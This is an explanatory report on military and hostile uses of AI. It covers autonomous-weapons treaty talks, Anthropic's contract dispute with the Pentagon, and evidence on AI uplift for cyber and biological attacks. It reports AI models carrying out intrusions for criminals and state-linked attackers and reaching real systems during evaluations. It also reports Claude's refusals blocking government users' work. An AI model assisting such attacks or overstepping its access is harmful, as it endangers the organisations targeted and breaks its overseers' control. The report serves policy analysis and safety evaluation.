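- Nobody can stop the weapon once it has started.
- It kills indiscriminately.
- It learns by itself and develops abilities beyond what people expected.

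A weapon has to meet all five conditions in the Chinese definition to be banned, so installing an off switch would be enough to exempt it. The drone that Ukrainian investigators say chose its own target in Zaporizhzhia had no antenna, so nobody could have recalled it, but there is no sign that it was learning new abilities in flight. It would therefore be acceptable under the Chinese definition, or at most regulated.

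Under its own definition, China can support a ban without giving up any weapon it is likely to want. A more generous reading is that the definition describes the most dangerous systems and China is willing to regulate the others. The test will be which restrictions China accepts on weapons outside the definition.

India has long argued that a binding treaty is premature and that discussions belong in the CCW. In 2023 it voted against the General Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons, but it was not among the five opponents in October 2026. India has two nuclear-armed rivals on its borders, so it has reason to fear rules that they might evade.

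Israel argues that existing law is sufficient and that autonomy can help armies distinguish targets more accurately. It voted against the 2026 resolution. CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) lists it with the United States and Russia among the arms producers whose opposition weakened the November agreement. Israel also makes and exports autonomous weapons, including the Harpy, so a ban could reduce both its military capability and its sales.

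### Britain, France and Germany

Accounts of the European positions conflict, partly because a government can support negotiations without supporting a binding treaty. None of the three governments voted against the October resolution, but they still might not ratify a protocol.

France and Germany helped develop the two-tier approach. In a 2022 working paper with five other European countries, they proposed outlawing weapons that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command, and regulating the rest. The expert group's draft has a similar structure. The proposed ban was narrow, because very few armies want a weapon outside their own chain of command. The two countries had earlier suggested starting with a political declaration instead of a treaty.

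Britain has been more skeptical, traditionally holding that existing law is enough. In 2023 it joined the United States, Australia, Canada, Japan, Poland and South Korea in proposing draft articles based on that law. The articles would have ruled out weapons that cannot comply with existing law, without adding the broader prohibitions that the ICRC wants.

In a survey for the Future of Life Institute, 94% of British respondents supported a treaty to control AI weapons, and support was similarly strong in France and Germany. This is weak evidence of which treaty people would choose, because someone could want to "control" AI weapons and still oppose a rule that stopped their own army from using drones that keep working when their signals are jammed.

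### Voluntary declarations

Governments have had more success with non-binding declarations. More than 50 countries have endorsed a 2023 American declaration on the responsible military use of AI, which calls for testing, oversight by senior officials and the ability to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways. A separate series of international summits has produced similar statements. About 60 countries, including the United States, endorsed one in Seoul in 2024. At the next summit, in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed, and the United States and China did not.

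Voluntary norms can spread good practice quickly, and a military may follow them simply because they make its weapons more reliable. But the American argument for preferring them to a treaty is weaker when the United States does not sign the voluntary statement either.

In October 2026 the UN Institute for Disarmament Research announced a forum on military AI for governments, companies and researchers. The institute's director, Robin Geiss, was vague about what the forum would do, according to ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026). The institute is also drafting voluntary guidelines for companies that build military AI and studying how armed groups misuse AI. The United States, Russia, China, Britain and France cannot agree on a treaty, but they all fund the center that runs this work, perhaps because the work requires so little of them.

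### A treaty outside the CCW

Countries that want binding rules could negotiate them elsewhere. *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed* (Le Poidevin, 2026) reports that in den Bosch warned of a "breakaway treaty" months before the Review Conference. Grete Herlofson, head of the Norwegian Red Cross, urged Norway and other countries to prepare a parallel process modeled on the treaties against landmines and cluster munitions.

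Both of those treaties followed disappointment with the CCW. In 1996 its parties restricted anti-personnel mines but would not ban them. Canada then invited willing countries to finish a ban within about a year, and 122 signed it in December 1997. The negotiators could adopt the text by a two-thirds vote, so no single government could block it. Ten years later, after the CCW's parties failed to agree to negotiate on cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area, Norway led a similar effort to ban them. Countries adopted that ban in 2008.

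States could also adopt a treaty through the General Assembly, which doesn't require consensus. In 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked a treaty on the arms trade at a conference that did. Supporters took the same text to the Assembly, which adopted it days later by 154 votes to 3. The October 2026 vote suggests that a treaty on autonomous weapons could also win a majority, though some of the 163 states in favor might not vote for a binding treaty or for leaving the CCW.

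### What could it achieve without the major powers?

The United States, Russia, China, India and Israel have never joined either the landmine treaty or the cluster munitions treaty. The landmine ban still seems to have influenced some of them. For years, the United States largely stopped using anti-personnel mines outside Korea. Most countries that once produced such mines stopped. The Landmine Monitor, a research project by campaigners, found that recorded casualties fell from about 25 a day in 1999 to nine a day in 2013, though mine clearance and the end of several wars also contributed to the decline.

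A treaty on autonomous weapons could affect even countries that don't join it. Members could forbid their companies to build prohibited systems or supply parts for them, and banks might stop financing the manufacturers. If European allies joined and the United States did not, an American commander planning a joint operation with them might have to leave out certain drones. The treaty would also define which systems are prohibited, which would make it easier to accuse a country of building or using them even if it had never signed.

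But big armies could give up mines more easily than autonomy. Mines were a small part of their arsenals, while armies increasingly see autonomous drones as central to winning wars. Violations would also be harder to prove, since a mine is a recognizable object and a drone's autonomy depends on its software.

The older treaties have also lost members that felt threatened. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland have left the landmine ban because they fear a Russian attack, and Lithuania has also left the cluster munitions treaty. Countries in the same position might refuse to join a ban on autonomous weapons, or leave it when they most needed the weapons. A treaty that banned autonomous attacks on people but allowed them on tanks and missiles would be easier for these countries to keep.

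Leaving the CCW could also give the United States and Russia an excuse to stop talking. That would matter more if the talks were close to restraining them, but in November Russia rejected a text that did not even promise binding rules, and the United States had helped to weaken earlier versions. Supporters of a treaty could also take part in the expert group in 2027 while preparing the treaty elsewhere, and the prospect of rules written without them might give the major powers a reason to compromise.

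## Can an AI company refuse military uses of its models?

AI companies, like governments, can limit military uses of AI. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google own many of the most capable models and can write limits into their contracts with armed forces. In 2026 the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, tried to make Anthropic drop two such limits. Anthropic refused, and the government's response led to two lawsuits. The company has won one and lost the other so far.

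### What each side wanted

US defense and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), the Pentagon gave the company a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025. Anthropic's terms for the military were looser than those for ordinary customers and allowed even offensive cyber operations, but they always banned "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare".

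In fall 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept those two. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every department contract for AI services.

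Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had no interest in the two uses Anthropic prohibited, mass domestic surveillance and deploying autonomous weapons, but wanted to use AI for "all lawful purposes", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). An Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the last contract draft contained "legalese that would allow those safeguards to be disregarded at will". The two sides may also have meant different things by "autonomous". DW quotes Parnell ruling out weapons that operate without human involvement, but the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon includes weapons that a person supervises and can override.

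On February 24 Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and gave him until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would label it a "supply chain risk", or might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. The act gives the president powers over private industry for national defense. Amodei called these threats contradictory, since one implied that Anthropic was a danger and the other that it was essential. He refused on February 26, writing that some uses were "simply outside the bounds of what today's technology can safely and reliably do".

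### The government's measures and the courts

The next day President Trump and Hegseth announced their measures on social media, and on March 3 Hegseth formally labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk. He used two laws, which is why there are two lawsuits. On March 4 Emil Michael, the Pentagon's negotiator, wrote "I think we are very close here" in an email to Amodei about a new contract draft.

| Measure | What it does | Position in late November 2026 |
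|---|---|---|
| Trump's order | Tells all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products | Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco blocked it |
| Hegseth's order to contractors | Forbids military contractors to do any business with Anthropic | Judge Lin blocked it |
| Risk label under a law from 2010 | Excludes Anthropic from purchases for national security systems | Judge Lin struck it down |
| Risk label under a law from 2018 | Keeps Claude out of Pentagon systems and contractors' defense work | A federal appeals court upheld it |

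In her August 27 order, Judge Lin found that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticizing it in public. She also found that the 2010 law did not apply, because Congress had written it for an "adversary" who might sabotage a military system, not for a company that openly insists on its contract terms. Her order left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude.

On September 25 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other label by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives a detailed account of the opinion. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the 2018 law covers the risk of "any person" manipulating a product to deny its function, and that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had meant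 deceptive acts such as sabotage. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would also have to choose between accepting Hegseth's demands and risking the label.

The difference between the two laws explains much of the disagreement, and the D.C. Circuit majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower one. But the courts also disagreed about the government's motive. Lin pointed to Michael's memorandum justifying the label, in which he complained of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The majority concluded that the Pentagon had excluded the company for rejecting a contract term, not for its views on AI.

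Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, wrote on November 20 that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, an American company can refuse the Pentagon's terms, but it risks losing other defense business too. Anthropic estimated that all the measures combined would cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue.

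### What a limit can do on a classified network

Anthropic's ban on autonomous warfare relied only on its customer's promise to follow it. Once the company had delivered a model to the Pentagon's systems, it could not see what users typed, change the model or shut it down. Software on the military version gave each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic could not see the scores, and the software could not block anything.

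The company would therefore have to learn of a violation from someone else, which is roughly how it came to ask about one operation. According to media reports that Anthropic submitted to the court, it raised concerns with the contractor Palantir about Claude's role in the January 2026 capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Michael cited the episode as a reason for distrust, though Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use. If Anthropic did discover a violation, it could complain, sue or refuse to supply the next version, but it could not stop an attack.

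A company can also train a model to refuse certain requests, and that training still applies when the model runs on a classified network. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Katsas noted Claude's restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. One of these incidents, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, involved the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

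Michael at first warned that Anthropic might disable Claude in the middle of an operation. The government later dropped that claim and argued that the company could secretly alter the next version. The Pentagon tests each version before using it, but tests can miss rare behavior. If a model wrongly refuses one request in 10,000, a tester who tries 1,000 requests has about a 90% chance of seeing no wrongful refusals. The worry about secret changes is reasonable, but it applies to every supplier, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than other AI models of its kind.

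The same arithmetic supports Anthropic's position, because if rare refusals are hard to find in testing, rare cases in which a model mistakes a civilian for a soldier are hard to find too.

### Does the company know best?

Anthropic's first argument was that it knew where its models were unreliable. In a January email to the Pentagon, Amodei wrote that the company based its proposed limits on its understanding of the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", and that it was not second-guessing how the military runs its operations.

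A developer knows things about its model that its customers don't, so they have good reason to listen when it warns them about a weakness. But this does not show that the developer should make the final decision. The Pentagon knows more about the battlefield and can test the model on its own scenarios, while Anthropic cannot see how the military uses it. An aircraft maker can say that a plane is unsafe in a storm, and an air force may still decide that a mission is worth the risk.

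The reliability argument could also stop applying as models improve. If a later model made fewer targeting mistakes than soldiers do, Anthropic would need another reason to refuse. Its objection to mass surveillance is mainly about civil liberties, so better models would not weaken it in the same way.

Anthropic's other argument, that a company may choose what it sells, does not depend on how good the model is. Businesses often turn down customers, and Amodei offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Hegseth replied publicly that Anthropic wanted "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". But refusing to sell is a veto only if nobody else can supply the product, and Hegseth had told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other vendors.

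This reply is weaker when one company is far ahead. In April, weeks after the blacklisting, White House officials were discussing how to work with Anthropic on its new model, Mythos, and the National Security Agency had reportedly begun to use it. If the government could not get an equally good model elsewhere, Anthropic's refusal would in practice limit what the military could do.

### Elected leaders and soldiers in danger

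The government's best argument is democratic accountability, since voters can replace a president but not Amodei. The D.C. Circuit majority wrote that "it is the President and the Secretary of War" who must balance the competing risks. A company that refuses to help with autonomous weapons could also refuse to help defend an ally its owners dislike. The government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, told the judges in May that there was a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

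This is a strong argument against letting a supplier control operations once the military depends on its product, but a much weaker one for punishing a company that states its limits before signing. Elected leaders can decide how to use force without requiring every private company to take part.

The government also argues that a supplier's limits could lead to deaths. Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained models might shut down unexpectedly and make military operations fail, as Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports. Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon in December 2025 that it would have to call them in real time for an exception to a limit.

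If that is accurate, the arrangement would have been unworkable in an emergency. The Patriot crew that shot down a British jet in 2003 had about one minute to decide, which is too little time to phone an AI company. But the two sides could solve this by agreeing on exceptions in advance, such as for missile defense, or by using different software for those tasks. Soldiers who rely on a model also need it not to fire at the wrong target.

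### When the law lags behind the technology

Limiting a model to "all lawful uses" would be sensible if the law covered what AI makes possible, but Amodei argued that AI changes surveillance "in ways that existing law was not written to address".

For example, American agencies have bought phone location data from commercial brokers without a warrant. Suppose an analyst needs an hour to turn such data into a profile of one person. Profiling all 340 million Americans would take 170,000 analysts a full year, so there was little need for a law against it. A language model could do the same work with very few people.

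The Pentagon writes many of the rules on autonomous weapons itself, in a directive it can revise. A supplier that agrees to all lawful uses therefore also agrees to any lawful use the Pentagon later permits.

The government can reply that Congress should fix outdated laws and that companies should not write their own. Legislation would be better in principle, because it would bind the Pentagon whichever model it bought. But Congress may take years to act, and a contract can protect people in the meantime. That protection is fragile, because a company can change its mind as easily as a department can.

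### What other companies accept

In 2018, after thousands of employees protested its work on Project Maven, Google pledged not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. It removed both pledges in February 2025. Explaining the change, two Google executives said that democracies should lead in developing AI and that companies and governments should work together to support national security.

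OpenAI removed a general ban on "military and warfare" uses from its policies in January 2024. It announced an agreement with the Pentagon hours after the break between the Pentagon and Anthropic, then published parts of the contract. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's "all lawful use" standard earlier in the month of the break. Google reportedly signed a similar agreement for classified work in April.

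| Company | What its military terms rule out | Who can check |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (until the dispute) | Mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare | The Pentagon; Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude |
| OpenAI | Domestic mass surveillance, and independently directing autonomous weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control | The Pentagon, plus OpenAI's own safety software and security-cleared staff |
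| Google | Reportedly, domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons without "appropriate" human oversight | Mainly the Pentagon; Google reportedly has no veto over lawful operations |
| xAI | Reportedly, only what the law forbids | The Pentagon |

OpenAI's terms appear similar to Anthropic's, but they ban directing autonomous weapons only where another rule already requires human control. OpenAI says the contract refers to the rules in force when it was signed, so the Pentagon could not loosen the limit by rewriting its 2023 directive. But that directive does not require a human in the loop, so the clause may forbid very little.

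OpenAI's technical limits may matter more. It said its models would run only in the cloud, not on weapons, so a drone that lost its radio link could not use them. But a model in a data center could still choose targets and send them to drones whose links worked. Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater" in an internal memo that leaked to the press.

### If a rival takes the work

If another company accepts the terms that Anthropic rejected, the Pentagon can still do what Anthropic wanted to prevent. The refusal may make matters worse if the replacement model is less reliable or its developer is less interested in how it fails. A company that keeps supplying the Pentagon can at least warn it about the model's failures.

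Replacing a supplier takes time, and Trump gave the Pentagon six months to phase out Claude. The dispute also drew public attention to contract terms that officials and companies usually negotiate in private. It may have helped OpenAI get some limits of its own, though there is no way to know what the company would have accepted otherwise.

A refusal would have much more effect if all the leading developers set the same limits. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in court, though their companies had agreements with the Pentagon. A united refusal would strengthen the government's complaint about unelected executives, because the military would have nowhere else to buy a comparable model. The military could then build its own, use an open-weight model, or try to force a company to cooperate under the Defense Production Act. Hegseth threatened to use the act against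 Anthropic but never did, so neither court had to decide whether the act would have allowed him to remove the limits.

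## What could a hostile actor do with powerful AI?

Contract terms may restrain an army, but criminal gangs and terrorists would ignore them. The danger a model adds depends on its uplift, meaning how much more these people can do with it than with the other tools available to them.

How much an AI model helps a hostile actor depends on what they could do without it. A model that explains how viruses spread adds nothing for someone who could learn the same thing from a textbook. A slightly better model also adds little if a dangerous one is already available, even though either could be used to do harm. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial based on this kind of comparison. Novices had five hours to plan how to recreate a dangerous virus, using either a new model, Beam, or an existing Chinese one, Kimi K3. The trial was small, and its result was not statistically significant.

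Ratios can also mislead. A model that doubles the chance of success from 20% to 40% is far more worrying than one that quadruples it from one in a million to four in a million.

### How researchers measure uplift

The easiest way to test whether a model has dangerous knowledge is to ask it questions that experts find hard. On a test of solving problems in virology laboratories, the leading model got 43.8% right, while virologists answering within their own specialties got 22.1%, according to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026). Such a score shows that the model has the knowledge, but not that a novice could get it out of the model, because experts wrote the questions and novices often don't know what to ask.

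In a controlled trial, researchers give some novices a model, let the others use only the internet, and compare the results. This measures uplift directly, but it can take months, and developers may have released better models by the time the results appear. Participants also have to work on plans or harmless substitutes, because it would be unethical to ask them to make a weapon.

To test whether a model can carry out cyberattacks, researchers build a simulated network, called a "cyber range", and let the model try to break in. This shows what the model can do by itself, but not how much it would help a human hacker.

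Records of real attacks avoid these artificial conditions, but they include only attacks that somebody detected and disclosed. Investigators also rarely know what the attackers would have managed without AI.

Researchers disagree about how much uplift should count as dangerous. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) proposes a demanding standard for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The scenario must involve at least 100 casualties, and users must succeed in producing and deploying the weapon, not just in writing a good plan. No ethical trial could test this directly, so researchers have to infer whether users would succeed from their performance on easier tasks.

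### The UK's hardest cyber test

In late 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, had three OpenAI models attack a simulated company network called Zero Energy. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two newer models succeeded in every completed run and the older one never did. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the details:

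| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded twelve times in a row. It might still fail sometimes, but a model that succeeded 75% of the time would have only a 3% chance of such a streak. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. At the median cost, $10,000 would pay for about 60 attacks on similar networks.

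AISI spent five months building the network, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK's cyber defense agency, reviewed its design. Unlike AISI's earlier ranges, Zero Energy had no deliberate weak path for models to find, so the models had to do their own security research, including forming hypotheses, testing them and building tools.

*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes several conditions that made the attack easier. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. The network had automated protection, but no people or AI systems responded to the intrusion. One standard Windows defense was off because it did not work well in the simulation, and a configuration error gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended.

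On the other hand, Zero Energy had no careless employees or forgotten old computers, which many real networks have. AISI also thinks better supporting software, a larger budget or human guidance could improve the models' results.

The public would not get the same model that AISI tested. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests of attempts to get around its cyber safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A persistent attacker can still keep trying until the company notices.

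OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for cyber risk, and AISI said its results supported that rating for both Astra models. Under OpenAI's rules, a model can receive this rating by planning and carrying out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the AI security company Irregular, found a meaningful risk to real systems but no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. Both findings could be right, because the two evaluations used different targets and the models in AISI's test had an unintended head start.

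A model that fails one of these tests may also succeed with better tools. The consulting firm Booz Allen tested 18 models on a live network, and only Claude Mythos completed the break-in. But cheap additional software then let other models match it, according to *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (Constantin, 2026).

Progress has been very fast. In April 2026 AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete an earlier range, a small and weakly defended company network. It succeeded in three of ten attempts, and a newer version later succeeded in six, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. By mid-November GPT-6.2 Astra was completing a much better defended range every time. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

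### Attacks that have already happened

Attackers have mostly used AI to exploit ordinary security weaknesses faster. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organizations and extort them. That November it reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 targets. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80% to 90% of the work, but only a few of the intrusions succeeded, and Claude sometimes invented login details.

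On October 22, 2026, the European Commission detected what its spokesperson called an "AI-generated" campaign against its systems. The attack reportedly disrupted payroll and other staff services for more than ten days. Martin (2026), in *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool*, writes that the attackers reportedly used ARTEX, a publicly available AI hacking tool. The FBI says both criminals and state-sponsored groups use it. The Commission had found no evidence of a broad breach of staff data and knew of no ransom demand. It had also not identified the attackers, according to Cameron (2026), in *European Union hit by 'AI-generated' cyber attack*.

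In November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. But it said attackers were exploiting no new weaknesses, and that good security practice could have prevented nearly everything it had seen. The agency described the attackers' AI tools as fast, cheap and thorough, but noisy and therefore easy to detect (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

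These attacks look much less sophisticated than what the Astra models did in AISI's test, probably in part because many attackers use cheaper models that anyone can download. Attackers also don't need original research when easy weaknesses are so common. In the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed login details.

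### Trials in biology

The largest trial in a physical laboratory found little benefit from models. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in 2025, the participants worked with a harmless virus on five tasks that together resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers gave 77 randomly chosen participants internet access and the leading models of the time, without safety filters. The other 76 had only the internet.

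Four people with models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five without (6.6%). Chance could easily explain this difference. The models seemed more useful for some individual tasks, such as growing cells, where 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without.

The combined results from all the tasks suggested that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. But the uncertainty ranged from 0.74 to 2.62 times, so the models might have lowered people's success rate or more than doubled it.

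So few people finished that the trial could have missed a real effect. If the models had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it.

The benefit was much larger for work on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 novices on difficult biology questions and design problems. Novices with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. They also beat experts working without AI on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison, though the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and the novices had ample time. Nearly 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

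Both studies used models from around mid-2025, so better models cannot explain the different results. The results more likely differ because a correct answer on a screen is only a small part of making an experiment work.

Anthropic and OpenAI have taken precautions without having shown that a novice could make a biological or chemical weapon with their models' help. Anthropic's trials found that its models notably helped novices plan how to acquire biological weapons. Zhang and colleagues write that this finding contributed to the company's 2025 decision to put Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3, a stricter set of protections. That year, OpenAI also began treating some of its leading models as "High" capability in biology and chemistry.

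### Do materials and skill remain the bottleneck?

Sceptics argue that information was never the main obstacle to a biological or chemical attack. An attacker also needs materials, equipment, practical skill, and often several people who can work together without anyone reporting them. Hong and colleagues gave participants a fully equipped laboratory and a stock of materials, yet about 95% failed.

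The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo is the sceptics' best historical example. It had money, laboratories and trained scientists, but its biological attacks in the 1990s failed. Its nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed more than a dozen people, far fewer than it could have killed.

Newer models still have trouble with laboratory decisions. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave AI agents the records of 20 real research projects and asked them what to do next. The best agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the criteria for a good decision.

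Some of this evidence also supports the opposite view. Experts had expected growing cells to be hard to learn without a teacher, but more than half of Hong's participants did it using only the internet. The agents in LabBench did better after a one-sentence hint, which suggests they had the necessary knowledge but didn't apply it. Someone with a little training might supply that hint.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) found another reason for the poor results in Hong's trial. Participants' conversations with the models showed that the models had often given wrong advice. Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice. If bad advice was part of the problem, the trial underestimates what current models could do. But better advice might still not lead to better laboratory work, and researchers would need to repeat the trial with newer models to find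 out.

Removing one bottleneck can matter even if several others remain. Suppose a hypothetical attack requires five independent steps, each with a 20% chance of success. The chance of completing all five is about 0.03%. If AI raised the chance of success to 80% for only two steps, the overall chance would rise 16-fold, to about 0.5%. The sceptics would still be right that most attempts fail. Their argument is strongest if one of the remaining steps is nearly impossible, because help with the others would then make little difference.

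I think the sceptics are probably right about complete beginners using 2025 models, but the evidence is much less reassuring about people with some scientific training using models from late 2026.

### States, groups and individuals

A powerful state already employs skilled hackers and scientists, so AI mainly lets it do more and work faster. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) judges that AI is unlikely to change hostile actors' goals but highly likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency. For example, a spy agency that could attack 30 organizations at once without AI might attack 3,000 with it. States also have more to lose, because their victims can retaliate if they identify the attacker.

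An organized group may have money and committed members but lack a skill it needs. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with basic university training in biology may benefit more from AI than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. A group like Aum Shinrikyo, whose scientists worked outside their specialties, might therefore gain more than a state laboratory or a beginner. AI could also reduce the number of people a plot needs, leaving fewer who might inform the police.

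Powerful AI may give a lone individual an ability he did not have at all before. This is already plausible for cyberattacks, since the models in AISI's test needed only a goal and a few hundred dollars. Making a biological weapon still requires physical work that a model cannot do.

Individuals matter partly because there are so many of them. Suppose 10,000 people in the world want to cause mass death and each has a one-in-a-million chance of succeeding. The expected number of successful attacks is 0.01. If AI raised each person's chance to one in 10,000, the expected number would be one, even though any particular person would almost certainly fail. Threats of retaliation would do little to stop someone who expected to die.

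### Why attack and defense may gain unequally

AI that finds weaknesses in software can help both the people who fix them and the people who exploit them. PHP, a programming language that an estimated 70% of websites use, shows why the benefits may be unequal. On October 21, 2026, its developers released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. Security researchers had reported the flaws after audits using OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026).

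In this case, defenders seem to have benefited from AI first. But a fix protects a server only after someone installs it. If ten million servers had the flaws and owners fixed 99% of them within a day, 100,000 would still be open to attack. A published fix can also help attackers find the flaws in the old version, and AI could make that faster.

Word of the PHP flaws leaked early. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) reports that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) reports that by October 26 attackers had broken into a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but nobody had reported mass attacks. The defense mostly worked, but it disrupted services.

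Attackers can also take more risks with AI than defenders can. If an attacker's AI agent crashes a computer, the attacker can try another target. A hospital cannot let a defensive agent shut down its systems whenever the agent suspects an intrusion. The NCSC's David Chismon warned in September that defenders could not yet use AI as freely as attackers (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*).

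In the long run, defenders could gain the advantage. They can search their own code before releasing it, and each flaw they fix is one fewer for attackers to find. The developers of Linux, an operating system that runs many of the world's servers, fixed more than a thousand flaws in one month in 2026. But old equipment whose makers no longer update it will not get such fixes, and programmers keep introducing new flaws.

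The evidence on whether attackers or defenders are ahead is mixed. In early November, the NCSC said that companies were finding and fixing flaws faster than ever, while experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). Three weeks later, the agency reported a marked rise in attacks using AI. Both statements could be true if attackers were mainly using AI for attacks they would have carried out anyway. The NCSC still expects the total number of attacks to rise.

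Biological attacks are harder to defend against than cyberattacks, because vaccines usually take longer to develop and distribute than software fixes. In 2020, Britain and the United States authorized their first COVID-19 vaccines almost a year after the virus's genetic sequence was published. AI may help scientists design vaccines faster, but clinical trials and manufacturing would still take time, and a contagious virus could spread widely before they were finished.

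## How could powerful AI reach hostile actors?

Developers have more control over some of the ways powerful AI can spread than others. A company can close a customer's account in seconds, but it cannot take back a model file that has been stolen or published.

### Accounts under false names

The easiest way to get access to a frontier model is to sign up under a false identity. The user then has the same model and safeguards as any other customer until the company notices. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the Chinese state-linked group that used it against about 30 targets in 2025 presumably hid who or where it was. Anthropic closed the group's accounts as it found them.

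Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote in a 2026 memorandum that campaigns to copy American models had used "tens of thousands of proxy accounts", as quoted in ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’*.

The main defense is to check customers' identities and monitor what they do. Toner (2026), who studies AI policy at Georgetown University, told a US Senate committee that the leading companies have had "mixed success" with monitoring and preventing misuse. The companies also want their products to be easy to use, which limits how strict they can be.

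Because real threats are rare, mass monitoring can produce mostly false alarms, just as a nuclear warning system can. Suppose a company has 100 million users, of whom 1,000 are attackers, and its software catches 90% of the attackers but wrongly flags one in 1,000 of everyone else. It would flag 900 attackers and about 100,000 innocent people, so fewer than 1% of the flagged accounts would belong to attackers. The company could not simply ban them all, and it would still have missed 100 attackers.

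### Stolen weights and insiders

Someone who steals a model's weights, the file of trained parameters, can run the model where the developer cannot see or stop them. They can also retrain it to comply with requests it used to refuse.

No developer has publicly reported that a foreign government stole the weights of a leading closed model. This is weak reassurance, because a successful spy would keep quiet and the company would still have its own copy.

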